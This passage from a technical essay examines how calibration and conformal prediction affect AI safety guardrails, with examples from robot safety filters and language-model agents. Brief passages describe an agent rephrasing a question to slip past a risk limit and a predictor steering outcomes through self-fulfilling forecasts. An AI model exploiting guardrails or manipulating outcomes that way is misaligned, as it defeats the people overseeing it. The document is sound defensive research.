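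The proof holds however simple the first world is, so no method can give useless sets only when the distribution is strange. A Bayesian can still make useful predictions about individual cases because its prior makes most of the second worlds very improbable, but those predictions will be wrong if the world is one of them.

### Coverage by group

Conformal prediction can achieve coverage within each of a few large groups. The designer sorts the calibration cases into groups and computes a separate quantile for each. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage then reaches the target in every group if the data are exchangeable.

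Suppose the groups are ordinary and unusual actions, and the predictor is again the settled Bayesian. About half of the unusual actions in the calibration data did harm, and these have a score of 0.99. The quantile for the unusual group is therefore 0.99, so its prediction sets contain both "harm" and "no harm", while the sets for ordinary actions still contain only "no harm". The guardrail's decisions are now correct, even though the forecasts are as bad as before.

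Small groups lead to caution instead of error. With a 90% target and fewer than nine unusual cases in the calibration set, the quantile is infinite and the guardrail blocks every unusual action until more data arrive. But dividing the cases into many groups leaves few in each, so more of the prediction sets become uninformative. As with multicalibration, somebody also has to choose groups that separate the dangerous cases from the others.

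### Bounding the harms that get through

Coverage treats all mistakes alike, whereas a guardrail's designer cares mainly about harmful actions that it allows. *Conformal risk control* bounds the expected value of a loss chosen by the designer. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss in past case $i$ when the guardrail has caution level $\lambda$, and let $B$ be the largest possible loss. The designer uses the least cautious level for which

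$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + B\right) \le \alpha$$

The expected loss in the next case is then at most $\alpha$, provided that the cases are exchangeable and more caution never increases the loss. The extra $B$ stands in for the new case's unknown loss. If we knew that loss, we could choose the least cautious level at which the average loss over all $n+1$ cases was at most $\alpha$. The new case's expected loss would then also be at most $\alpha$, because exchangeability gives every case the same expected loss. Assuming the worst about the new case can only make the choice more cautious, which cannot increase the loss. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule reduces to split conformal prediction, which is how Angelopoulos and colleagues introduce it.

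For the guardrail, let the loss be 1 when it allows a harmful action and 0 otherwise, and let the target be 1%. Suppose the predictor gives the true probabilities and 10,000 calibration cases contain the expected numbers of harms. Allowing everything lets through 345 harms, which is well over the target. Blocking the unusual actions lets through 95, and (95 + 1)/10,001 is just under 1%, so the guardrail blocks those actions and allows the rest. With the settled Bayesian, the guardrail can't separate the two kinds of action and has to block everything. It then lets no harm through but is useless. With a 90% coverage target, the same forecasts allowed every harm.

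The target applies to all actions, so it has to be well below the overall rate of harm. A target of 4% would let every action through. The method also can't directly bound a total loss that includes unnecessary blocks, because more caution would increase that part of the loss. The correction $B$ requires more calibration cases when the worst possible loss is large. If the worst possible harm counts as 1,000 and the target is still 0.01, the designer needs at least 99,999 calibration cases, even if none of them had any loss.

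### When the new cases come from a different population

If the share of unusual actions rises from 5% to 50%, a set that contains only "no harm" covers 74.5% of cases instead of 96.55%. The 90% guarantee no longer applies because the past and future cases are not exchangeable.

A designer who knows how the mix has changed can correct for it. In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed that weighting each calibration case by $w(x)$ is enough, where $w(x)$ is the ratio of new to old frequency that Kim and colleagues used for multiaccuracy. In this example, the weight is 10 for unusual cases and about 0.53 for ordinary ones. With the true probabilities and a 90% target, the quantile rises from 0.01 to 0.5, and the sets for unusual actions, which were empty, now contain both answers. Overall coverage in the new population becomes 99.5%.

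This correction requires accurate weights, and the probability of harm in each context must not have changed. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, ask how much coverage is lost when nobody knows what the change is. Their method gives each past case a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, which the designer fixes in advance, usually with larger weights for recent cases. For independent cases,

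$$\text{lost coverage} \le \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d_i}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between past case $i$ and the new case. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that their two distributions give to any event, so no distinguisher that sees a single case can achieve a bigger gap. The proof imagines swapping the new case with a past one. If the swap would be hard to detect, the rank argument still nearly works.

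Suppose the distribution drifts slowly, so that $d_i$ grows by 0.0001 for each step back in time. With 1,000 past cases and equal weights, the coverage loss could be as much as 10 percentage points. If each weight is 1% smaller than the next more recent one, the loss is at most about 2 points. But the total weight also falls from 1,000 to about 99, which tends to make the prediction sets larger. On Australian electricity data, Barber and colleagues found that the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while the coverage of the weighted version stayed close to it. If the data are exchangeable, the fixed weights cause no loss of coverage.

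The bound helps only when the change is small. For the jump from 5% to 50% unusual actions, the distance is 0.45 for every old case. With 1,000 equally weighted cases, the bound allows a coverage loss of about 90 points, so it guarantees essentially no coverage. Setting all the weights to zero would reduce the bound on the loss to zero, but then every set would include every answer.

Designers often have new cases whose outcomes they don't know. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) uses such cases to estimate the lost coverage and to choose weights that reduce it. In each case, the true answer's score must lie between the lowest and highest scores of the possible answers. Comparing those limits with the calibration scores gives a bound on the lost coverage, averaged over all possible targets. The method can't help a predictor that misses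 the relevant distinction. For the settled Bayesian, the lowest and highest scores are 0.01 and 0.99 for every action, so they stay the same however many actions are unusual.

### Adapting to any sequence

For arbitrary and unknown changes, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that these extensions no longer apply, and points to a weaker guarantee, that coverage will be right on average over the whole stream. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, achieve this by adjusting the permitted miss rate after every round. Let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the set in round $t$ missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. The rate for the next round is

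$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is the target and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, each miss lowers the rate by 0.0045, which leads to larger sets, and each success raises it by 0.0005. The rate therefore stays level if there are nine successes for every miss.

For any sequence of outcomes, the average number of misses then satisfies

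$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma\, T}$$

The proof starts by bounding the rate $\alpha_t$. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set includes everything, so the next round can't be a miss and the rate rises. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, so the next round is a miss and the rate falls. The rate therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Its total change is $\gamma$ times the difference between the permitted and actual number of misses, so that difference stays bounded too. After 10,000 rounds with the settings above and a starting rate of 10%, the share of misses is between 8.2% and 11.8%.

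With a larger step size, the method reacts faster to change, but its sets swing between too large and too small. Gibbs and Candès tested a step size of 0.005 on daily changes in the prices of twelve stocks. They show results for four, chosen because the ordinary method clearly failed on them, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows differed from 90% by no more than chance would explain, and the method also did well on the other eight stocks.

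### Hitting the target with useless sets

A method can get exactly 90% coverage on any sequence without using the data, by repeatedly giving nine all-inclusive sets followed by one empty set.

Adaptive conformal inference can end up doing something similar. In the two-context example with the settled Bayesian's forecasts, sets that contain only "no harm" miss 3.45% of the time, less than the permitted 10%, so the rate $\alpha_t$ keeps rising. The calibration scores take only two values, so the sets stay the same until the rate reaches 1, after roughly 2,700 rounds. From then on, about one set in fifteen is empty, which brings the misses up to 10%. The empty sets occur regardless of whether an action is unusual, so the method meets its target by adding pointless misses while still missing the same harms.

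Researchers have proposed stricter standards. One is to compare the size of the sets with the shortest fixed interval that would have had the required coverage in hindsight. Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, proves that on exchangeable sequences a method can match that length, apart from a small minimum width, with a shortfall in coverage that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. On arbitrary sequences, small sets cost extra misses. If the intervals may be up to $\mu$ times as long as the best one, and the smallest width that matters is $m$, the number of misses can exceed the permitted number by a factor of order

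$$\frac{\ln(1/m)}{\ln \mu}$$

If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the minimum width is 0.001 and intervals may be up to five times too long, this is about 4, ignoring constants. A method that starts with small sets has to find the right scale by making mistakes, and no method can avoid this trade-off in general. Srinivas also proves that no single method is optimal for both kinds of sequence.

Another standard is coverage in each round. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, define regret as the sum over rounds of the expected gap between the target and the actual probability of coverage given the past. With a 90% target, the method that repeats nine all-inclusive sets and one empty one has a gap of 0.1 in nine rounds and 0.9 in the tenth, so its regret grows by an average of 0.18 per round.

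Their own method checks for stretches with too many or too few misses. When it finds one, it discards the older calibration data and starts again. For independent cases whose distribution changes abruptly $N$ times, its regret is at most of order $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$, up to logarithmic factors. With three changes in a million rounds, that is an average gap of about 0.002, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the distribution changes gradually, the regret is of order $\sqrt{T} + V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, where $V$ measures the total change in the distribution of scores. Liang and colleagues prove that no method of the same kind can do substantially better.

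Even zero regret doesn't guarantee coverage of the unusual cases. With a target of 96.55%, sets that always contain only "no harm" have exactly the right coverage in every round, but they miss every case of harm.

### Learning where the old model fails

Zhou and colleagues try to find the badly covered cases automatically. They assume that a model trained on old data is applied to a new population, and that its users have a small number of new cases with known outcomes. They use some of these cases to train a second model, called an audit model, which estimates the probability that the old model's best guess is right. They use the rest for calibration. In one version of the method, the audit model's estimates define the groups, for example one group for estimates of at most 90% and another for higher estimates.

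In the two-context example, the settled Bayesian's best guess is always "no harm", which is right for 99% of ordinary actions and 50% of unusual ones. An accurate audit model would separate the two kinds of action even if nobody had defined them as groups. The audit model requires no assumption about how the population changed. Predicting when the old model will fail can also be easier than retraining it.

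The guarantee weakens if the audit model puts cases in the wrong group. Coverage in a group can fall short of the target by up to $(1+\alpha)m/g$, where $m$ is the share of all cases that are misplaced and $g$ is the share that belong in that group. If the audit model misplaces 0.5% of all actions and unusual actions are 5% of the total, a 90% target guarantees only 79% coverage for unusual actions. If it misplaces 5% of all actions, there is no guarantee for unusual ones.

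## What happens when calibration is added to an existing model?

An audit model corrects an old model without replacing it. A developer could correct an approximately Bayesian predictor the same way. The predictor would keep forecasting from its posterior, and a separate program would compare past forecasts with outcomes and adjust each new forecast.

### Gaining calibration without losing knowledge

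Suppose a forecaster said 70% on many days and it rained on 40% of them. Changing all those forecasts to 40% makes them match how often it rained and doesn't change which days share a forecast. The calibration part of the squared error falls to zero, and the refinement part stays the same. Foster and Hart (2022) coined the title of their paper, *Calibeating*, for this because the corrected forecasts beat the original squared error by the whole calibration part.

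Recalibration preserves a forecaster's ability to distinguish between cases but does not improve it. In the two-context example, the informed but inaccurate forecaster assigns 0.04 to ordinary actions and 0.3 to unusual ones. Recalibration changes these to 0.01 and 0.5, which reduces the squared error from 0.0248 to 0.0219, the same error the true probabilities would give. The settled Bayesian's forecast changes from 0.01 to 0.0345 for every action, so the guardrail still allows all of them.

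This correction uses outcomes that nobody knew when the forecasts were due. Foster and Hart prove that a simple online rule does almost as well. Whenever the original forecaster gives some value, the rule announces how often the event happened in earlier cases with that value. If the original forecaster uses at most $k$ values in $t$ rounds, then

$$\text{new squared error} \le \text{old squared error} - \text{calibration part} + \frac{k(\ln t + 1)}{t}$$

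for any sequence of forecasts and outcomes. The last term is the cost of learning. With two forecast values it is 0.016 after 1,000 rounds and 0.002 after 10,000. The informed but inaccurate forecaster has a calibration part of 0.0029, so the bound guarantees an improvement only after about 7,000 cases.

The learning cost is small because a running average soon settles down. For $n$ outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_n$ that share a forecast value, let $\bar y_i$ be the average of the first $i$. Then

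$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar y_n)^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1-\frac1i\Big)(y_i-\bar y_{i-1})^2$$

The left side is the error from using the final average, which is known only in hindsight. The online rule's error is the right side without the factor $1-1/i$. The difference between the two errors is at most $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n$, which grows only like $\ln n$.

A neural network rarely gives the same number twice, so the developer has to round its forecasts or fit a curve to them. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023) fits an S-shaped curve that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, and updates the curve as outcomes arrive to follow gradual changes. Calibeating then corrects the errors that remain when no such curve fits well.

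### When a lower squared error leads to worse decisions

Squared error matters only indirectly for a guardrail. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that a forecaster who is calibrated in the usual sense is also calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule, but that the same does not hold for calibeating. In one example, four equally common kinds of action have harm probabilities of 0, 0.08, 0.5 and 1. Two forecasters group them differently, and both are perfectly calibrated. The guardrail again loses 1 for blocking a harmless action and 19 for allowing a harmful one.

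| Forecaster | Forecasts for the four kinds | Squared error | Guardrail's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0.08, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Replacement | 0.04, 0.04, 0.5, 1 | 0.082 | 0.505 |

The replacement calibeats the original, but a guardrail that uses its forecasts allows the actions with an 8% chance of harm. Foster and Hart avoid this with complete calibeating, which requires the new forecasts to be calibrated within each combination of old and new forecasts. The replacement fails this requirement because harm follows 8% of the time when the original forecast is 0.08 and the new one is 0.04. Once a forecaster meets the requirement, nobody with bounded payoffs can make better decisions by also looking at the original forecasts.

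The simple online rule keeps the original groups, but it can fail when its predictions are compared with a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.05, an adversary like Dawid's could make the guardrail allow every harmful action and block every harmless one. The guardrail's average loss would then be 1.9, twice the loss from always allowing or always blocking.

Multicalibration can improve both forecasts and the decisions based on them. In *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings*, Colini Baldeschi, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2026) start with any predictor and a list of rules for turning its predictions into decisions. As with an omnipredictor, they correct the predictions until treating them as correct is nearly as good as following the best rule on the list. Instead of adding "block unusual actions" as a manual patch, a developer could put that rule on the list.

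Adding calibration takes more data than testing the rules and keeping the best one. For a problem of fixed size and a tolerance of 0.01, it takes about 100 times as much, ignoring constants. Starting with a more accurate predictor reduces the number of cases needed, which is a reason to begin with a good Bayesian one. For the large-scale boosting method, Haimovich and colleagues prove a bound on the multicalibration error for new cases that shrinks in proportion to the inverse sixth root of the amount of data. Reducing that bound tenfold would take a million times as much data, although the actual error may fall faster.

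### Conformal sets from a Bayesian model

A Bayesian can make a 90% prediction set by adding answers, most probable first, until their total probability reaches 90%. *CBMA* (2025) notes that the share of such sets that contain the truth is often not 90%. Conformal prediction can keep the Bayesian's ranking of the answers and use past cases to choose the cutoff. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), under certain technical assumptions the resulting sets are the best, by the Bayesian's own standard, of all sets with the required coverage.

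*Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) avoids refitting the model repeatedly, as full conformal prediction requires, by reweighting samples from the existing posterior as if the new case were already in the data. According to *A Category-Theoretic Analysis of Conformal Prediction* (2025), if the model's predictions are stable, the conformal sets approach the Bayesian ones as data accumulate.

The Bayesian model can in turn make the prediction sets smaller. Deliu and Liseo (2025) also emphasize this benefit in *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*. Suppose a bus takes about 20 minutes on one route and 50 on another, and passengers don't know which it will take. A single interval covering both times has to include the unlikely times in between, but a set based on the posterior can leave them out. In a test where the distribution had several peaks, the method in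 *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection* (2026) reduced the average set size from 4.82 to 2.07 this way and still met its coverage requirement.

### A Bayesian reading of conformal prediction

An unlucky calibration set can make conformal risk control too lenient, just as it can lower the coverage of prediction sets. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) calculates how likely this is.

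Sort the $n$ calibration losses from smallest to largest. They divide the range of possible losses into $n+1$ slices, and each slice contains an unknown share of future cases. For independent cases from one continuous distribution, every combination of shares that adds up to one is equally likely, whatever the distribution. Now assume the worst, that every case in a slice has the loss at its upper end, with the largest possible loss $B$ for the top slice. The expected loss is then at most

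$$L^{+}=\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}U_i\,\ell_{(i)}, \qquad \ell_{(n+1)}=B$$

where $U_i$ is the share in slice $i$ and $\ell_{(i)}$ is the $i$th smallest loss. Each share averages $1/(n+1)$, so the mean of $L^+$ is exactly the number that conformal risk control compares with its target. Snell and Griffiths use the whole distribution instead, and require $L^+$ to be below the target with 95% probability. The result holds for every prior over loss distributions that is consistent with the data, so nobody has to choose one.

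In 10,000 simulated trials with ten calibration cases each, conformal risk control exceeded the target in 20.92% of trials, and the stricter rule did so in 0.11%. Another test used a program that lists the objects in photographs, with 1,000 calibration photographs per trial. The loss was the share of objects the program missed.

| Method | Trials over the target | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
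| Conformal risk control | 43.76% | 2.93 |
| Snell and Griffiths, 95% | 5.11% | 3.04 |
| An older high-probability method | 0.0% | 3.57 |

With this much calibration data, conformal risk control keeps the expected risk almost exactly at the target, so it is not surprising that the measured risk exceeds the target nearly half the time. The stricter rule mostly prevents this, with sets that are only 4% larger.

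The drawback can be greater for a guardrail. In the conformal risk control example with 10,000 cases, the guardrail blocked the unusual actions and let 95 harms through, just within the 1% target. The probability that $L^+$ is below 1% is only about two-thirds. Under the 95% rule, the guardrail would have to block everything until it had roughly 100,000 calibration cases. The rule also requires future cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, and the loss to have a known maximum.

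### What the correction destroys

Probabilities from one Bayesian posterior are consistent with one another, but correcting them for calibration can make them inconsistent. Suppose an action could cause a fire or a leak but not both, and the predictor gives the fire a probability of 0.02 and the leak 0.03. It must then give "a fire or a leak" a probability of 0.05. If past events with a forecast of 0.02 happened 4% of the time, while forecasts of 0.03 and 0.05 were accurate, the corrected probabilities are 0.04, 0.03 and 0.05, although the first two add up to 0.07. A guardrail with a risk limit of 0.06 would block the action if it added the two separate risks, but allow it if it used the single probability for "a fire or a leak". An agent that can choose how to phrase the question could exploit the difference.

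A better correction curve can't prevent this. If a curve $f$ preserves all such sums, then $f(a+b)=f(a)+f(b)$ whenever $a+b$ is at most 1. Events with probability 1 must also keep that probability, so $f(1)=1$. The only curve from [0, 1] to itself that meets both conditions is $f(p)=p$, which leaves every prediction unchanged.

Calibration can also distort comparisons between forecasts. The Scientist AI guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too much. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.01 if the predictor stays silent and 0.02 if it answers, a rise of 0.70 in log-odds. A correction that changes both probabilities to 0.0345 would hide that rise. The corrected values are also no longer posterior probabilities, so the results Bengio and colleagues proved about matching the posterior don't apply to them.

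Prediction sets lose even more of this structure. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) points out that a Bayesian prediction is a probability distribution, which people can update with new evidence, combine with other predictions and use to compare decisions. Conformal prediction gives only a rule for producing sets, and turning those sets into a distribution requires a further choice. If two bus trips each have a set with 90% coverage, we can conclude only that both sets contain the true travel times at least 80% of the time. A Bayesian's joint distribution also gives a probability for any total travel time.

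These losses matter less if the original forecasts were already inconsistent, as a neural network's approximation to a posterior may well be. Consistency also has limited value when every theory is false. The settled Bayesian, for example, is consistent but allows every harmful action. A developer could use the original forecasts for reasoning and the corrected ones only for the final comparison with a threshold. Moving the corrected forecasts to the nearest consistent values would make them add up again but could undo the calibration.

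### Safety filters for robots

Robotics researchers have tested this kind of correction on physical systems. A robot's world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will change if the robot makes a planned movement. A safety filter uses these predictions to replace dangerous movements with safer ones.

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. One world model used only a camera, and the other also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger. Before calibration, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused spills. The model with touch made this mistake once in 50 trials.

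They then recorded 50 spills and used conformal prediction to set each filter's threshold so that about 12% of spills would get through. They tested each filter in 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

| World model | Threshold for blocking | Spills let through | Harmless pours allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.02 | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 0.24 | 14% | 60% |

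Calibration made the camera's filter about as safe as the other one. Each let through seven spills in 50 trials, close to the target of six. But the camera couldn't show whether the bottle was full, so its filter could meet the target only by also blocking most harmless pours.

Calibrating a threshold can't fix every gap in a world model. In another experiment, the robot had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheated. With a camera-only filter, the robot failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials because the filter had learned the wrong emergency action. Kim and colleagues then retrained the world model to predict thermal images as well, though the robot still used only an ordinary camera during the test. With the new filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

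Cao and Bansal (*When World Models Lie*, 2026) adjust the filter's caution while the robot moves. At each step, the filter compares the world model's last prediction with what the cameras then show. Adaptive conformal inference turns recent errors into a radius around the next prediction, and the filter judges safety by the worst state within that radius. In one simulation, a car reached a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Another filter relied on disagreement among several predictors, but they all made similar mistakes, so it gave no warning and the car crashed. The new filter relied on the observed errors, which rose at once, and it steered the car away.

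The researchers also ran 480 trials in which a robot arm replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. When the camera images arrived late, the new method prevented twice as many failures as the best rival. Bayesian predictors can fail in the same way as the rival in the car simulation, because theories that share an error can make matching predictions.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings used on the real robot, it ensures that in at least 75% of runs, the prediction error exceeds the radius in at most 45% of steps plus a margin, which is about 11 percentage points for a 150-step run. Cao and Bansal say their method offers no formal guarantee of safety. The filter's interventions can also make new runs differ from the calibration runs, which would violate the guarantee's assumption of exchangeability.

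### Forecasts for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model might ignore or misuse a good forecast. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with no forecasts, with forecasts as optional advice, and with forecasts that can block an action. A language model made the forecasts by predicting the consequences of each action. The table gives the agents' scores out of 100 for obeying safety rules and completing tasks in office-style computer work.

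| Agent's model | Safety, no forecasts | Safety, advice | Safety, veto | Completion, no forecasts | Completion, veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Advice made two of the four agents less safe. The veto made all four safer in this setting, but used about six times as much text processing as running them without forecasts. In simulated household tasks, the veto raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed safely from 20% to 33%, but lowered it for the other three models. In separate tests on recorded actions, predictors could have high overall accuracy and still miss many of the risky cases.

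Zhao and colleagues also changed the information the Qwen agent received from the guardrail. Replacing the explanations with irrelevant text raised the agent's safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered task completion by about ten points. Reversing the forecasts gave a completion score of only 13.7 but a safety score of 90.1, probably because an agent that does very little breaks few rules. A safety score alone therefore can't show that a guardrail's forecasts are good.

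None of these conditions recalibrated the forecasts, but one replaced them with the actual results of running each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, no better than with ordinary forecasts. Checking each action this way didn't prevent violations later in the task.

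## What if answers change outcomes, or outcomes are never seen?

When a guardrail blocks an action, its forecast changes the outcome, and nobody learns what the action would have done. The two-context example so far includes neither complication. Online calibration also leaves out a forecast's effect on its own outcome, because in the game that Ji, Gu and others study, the adversary may react to every past forecast but not to the current one.

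### When the outcome responds to the forecast

Suppose an event happens if and only if its published forecast is below 50%. Dawid's adversary followed the same rule but had to predict the forecast, so a forecaster could defeat it by randomizing. Randomizing doesn't help here because the event depends on the forecast actually drawn, so the average calibration error is always at least 0.5.

Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, call forecasts *leaky* if the adversary sees them before choosing the outcome. Against this adversary, a forecaster can say 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. The event then happens every second day. The smooth error is tiny because smooth calibration treats the two forecasts as nearly the same. Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster can achieve smooth calibration against every adversary of this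 kind, using a fixed rule that needs only a limited number of recent rounds. Leaking the forecasts doesn't hurt a fixed rule, because the adversary could have computed the next forecast anyway.

If the probability of an outcome depends continuously on the forecast, smooth calibration leads to forecasts that match the probabilities they produce. Suppose the chance of a traffic jam is $0.8 - 0.6p$ when the published forecast is $p$, because a higher forecast keeps more drivers away. Only $p = 0.5$ equals the resulting chance of a jam, so most smoothly calibrated forecasts must end up close to $0.5$.

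A guardrail responds discontinuously to forecasts. Consider forecasts of the event "this unusual action does harm". If the forecast is 0.05 or less, the guardrail allows the action, which does harm half the time. If the forecast is higher, the guardrail blocks the action and no harm occurs. No single forecast is therefore correct. A smoothly calibrated forecaster would end up with forecasts on both sides of 0.05, with one in ten low enough for the guardrail to allow the action. Half of the allowed actions would do harm, so harm would follow 5% of forecasts near 0.05. The forecaster's record would look excellent, but the guardrail would be allowing dangerous actions only because calibration near 0.05 requires some harm to occur.

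The remedy is to forecast the outcome conditional on the action taken. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use the example of an epidemic. Suppose a forecast of many infections always leads to social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few infections leads to no distancing and many infections. Every unconditional forecast then fails, but the conditional forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" can be correct. For the guardrail, the corresponding forecast is the probability of harm *if the action goes ahead*, which is 0.5 for an unusual action whatever number anyone publishes.

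This works only if the forecast cannot affect the outcome in any other way. It could do so if an agent read the forecast and then carried out the action differently. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the condition blocks every way the forecast could influence the outcome.

### Two forecasts that both come true

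Some forecasts are self-fulfilling. Suppose a respected forecaster publishes the probability that a bank will fail this year. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. Otherwise they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance is 90%. Over many such banks, always forecasting 10% gives a perfectly calibrated record, and so does always forecasting 90%, but nine times as many banks fail with the 90% forecast.

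Squared error can't decide between them either, because its expected value is 0.09 for both. Small changes to the example make matters worse. If calm banks failed 20% of the time, a correct forecast of 0.2 would have an expected squared error of 0.16, while 0.9 would still have 0.09. A forecaster paid for accuracy would do better by starting the panic. To see why, let $g(p)$ be the probability of the event after forecast $p$:

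$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-y)^2\big] = \big(p-g(p)\big)^2 + g(p)\big(1-g(p)\big)$$

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures the outcome's uncertainty, which a forecaster can reduce by influencing the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail in this setting, and propose scoring only an estimate of the first term. For example, if the same forecast is published for two similar but unconnected banks, the product of the two errors equals that term on average. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.9 then both have an expected score of zero, so the forecaster no longer has a reason to cause a panic, but the score gives no basis for choosing which forecast to publish.

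*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave research on such problems its name. A predictor is *performatively stable* if no alternative would have a lower loss on the data that the predictor's deployment produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no alternative would have a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data its own deployment produces. If calm banks fail 20% of the time, forecasts of 0.2 and 0.9 are both stable, but only 0.9 is optimal for squared error. "Optimal" here refers to the chosen loss, which needn't reflect what is good for depositors.

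In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that correct public forecasts were generally impossible. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that they can exist. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows how to find them efficiently. A forecaster runs an online multicalibration algorithm on real cases, then deploys a predictor that picks one of the algorithm's past forecasting rules at random for each new case. With a million cases and 100 tests that vary continuously with the forecast, the error on every test is at most about 0.022 with 99% probability. The outcome may respond to the forecast in any way, even discontinuously.

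This covers only *outcome performativity*, in which a forecast can change the outcome of its own case but nothing else. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a school that offers extra help to students who a model predicts won't graduate. Car navigation doesn't qualify, since a driver's travel time depends on the app's forecasts for other drivers. A guardrail doesn't qualify either if agents change which actions they propose after seeing which ones it blocks.

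Perdomo also proves that these forecasts can be as inaccurate as possible. Suppose that a forecast of $p$ makes the event's probability $p + 0.01$ if $p$ is at most 0.5, and $p - 0.01$ if it is higher. Forecasts that switch between 0.5 and a value just above it pass every continuous test, but their squared error is about 0.25, the worst that any forecast could have in this example. A forecast of 0 or 1 would have an error of only 0.01. The stability that calibration methods lead to therefore does not guarantee accuracy.

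### Predicting under an intervention

Bengio and colleagues have the Scientist AI predictor answer a causal question instead. It estimates the probability of an event under an *intervention*, written do(·), which sets the published answer to some value $q$ regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. An answer is consistent if

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \text{do}(\text{publish } q)\big)$$

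where $Q$ is the predictor's probability for event $y$ in context $x$. In the first version of the bank example, the consistent answers are 0.1 and 0.9. The predictor doesn't choose between them. The *scaffold*, the ordinary program code around the predictor, does so by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted harm. It would publish 0.1.

If no answer is consistent, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. For the event "this unusual action does harm", a forecast just above the 0.05 threshold blocks the action and misses by about 0.05, while any forecast low enough to allow the action misses by at least 0.45. The scaffold would therefore publish the forecast just above 0.05. Blocking the action is the right decision, but the published number is not the probability of harm with or without the action.

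Another of their examples shows why the choice shouldn't be left to the predictor. A point moves one step left or right at a time. If the published forecast for a step to the right is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the true probability, so every forecast in this range is correct. A predictor could therefore steer the point to a target without ever being wrong, by forecasting 3/4 whenever the point is to the left of the target and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. It would cover ten steps in about 20 moves. Their symmetry condition on predictors rules out steering to a target on one side of the starting point, but not steering back to the starting point itself.

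The causal approach can choose between self-fulfilling answers, but it needs an accurate model of how people will respond. If depositors panic at any forecast above 5%, publishing a forecast of 10% would cause the run it was supposed to prevent. The predictor's theories might all be wrong about this, and training on fixed data wouldn't correct them after the banks failed. A calibration method would detect the error. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) combines parts of both approaches. Its method learns a model of how outcomes respond to decisions and requires that model to pass a class of indistinguishability tests. According to Perdomo, this can find optimal predictors and not just stable ones, but only for yes-or-no outcomes that depend on a finite set of decisions.

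### Can a non-agentic predictor learn from its own deployment?

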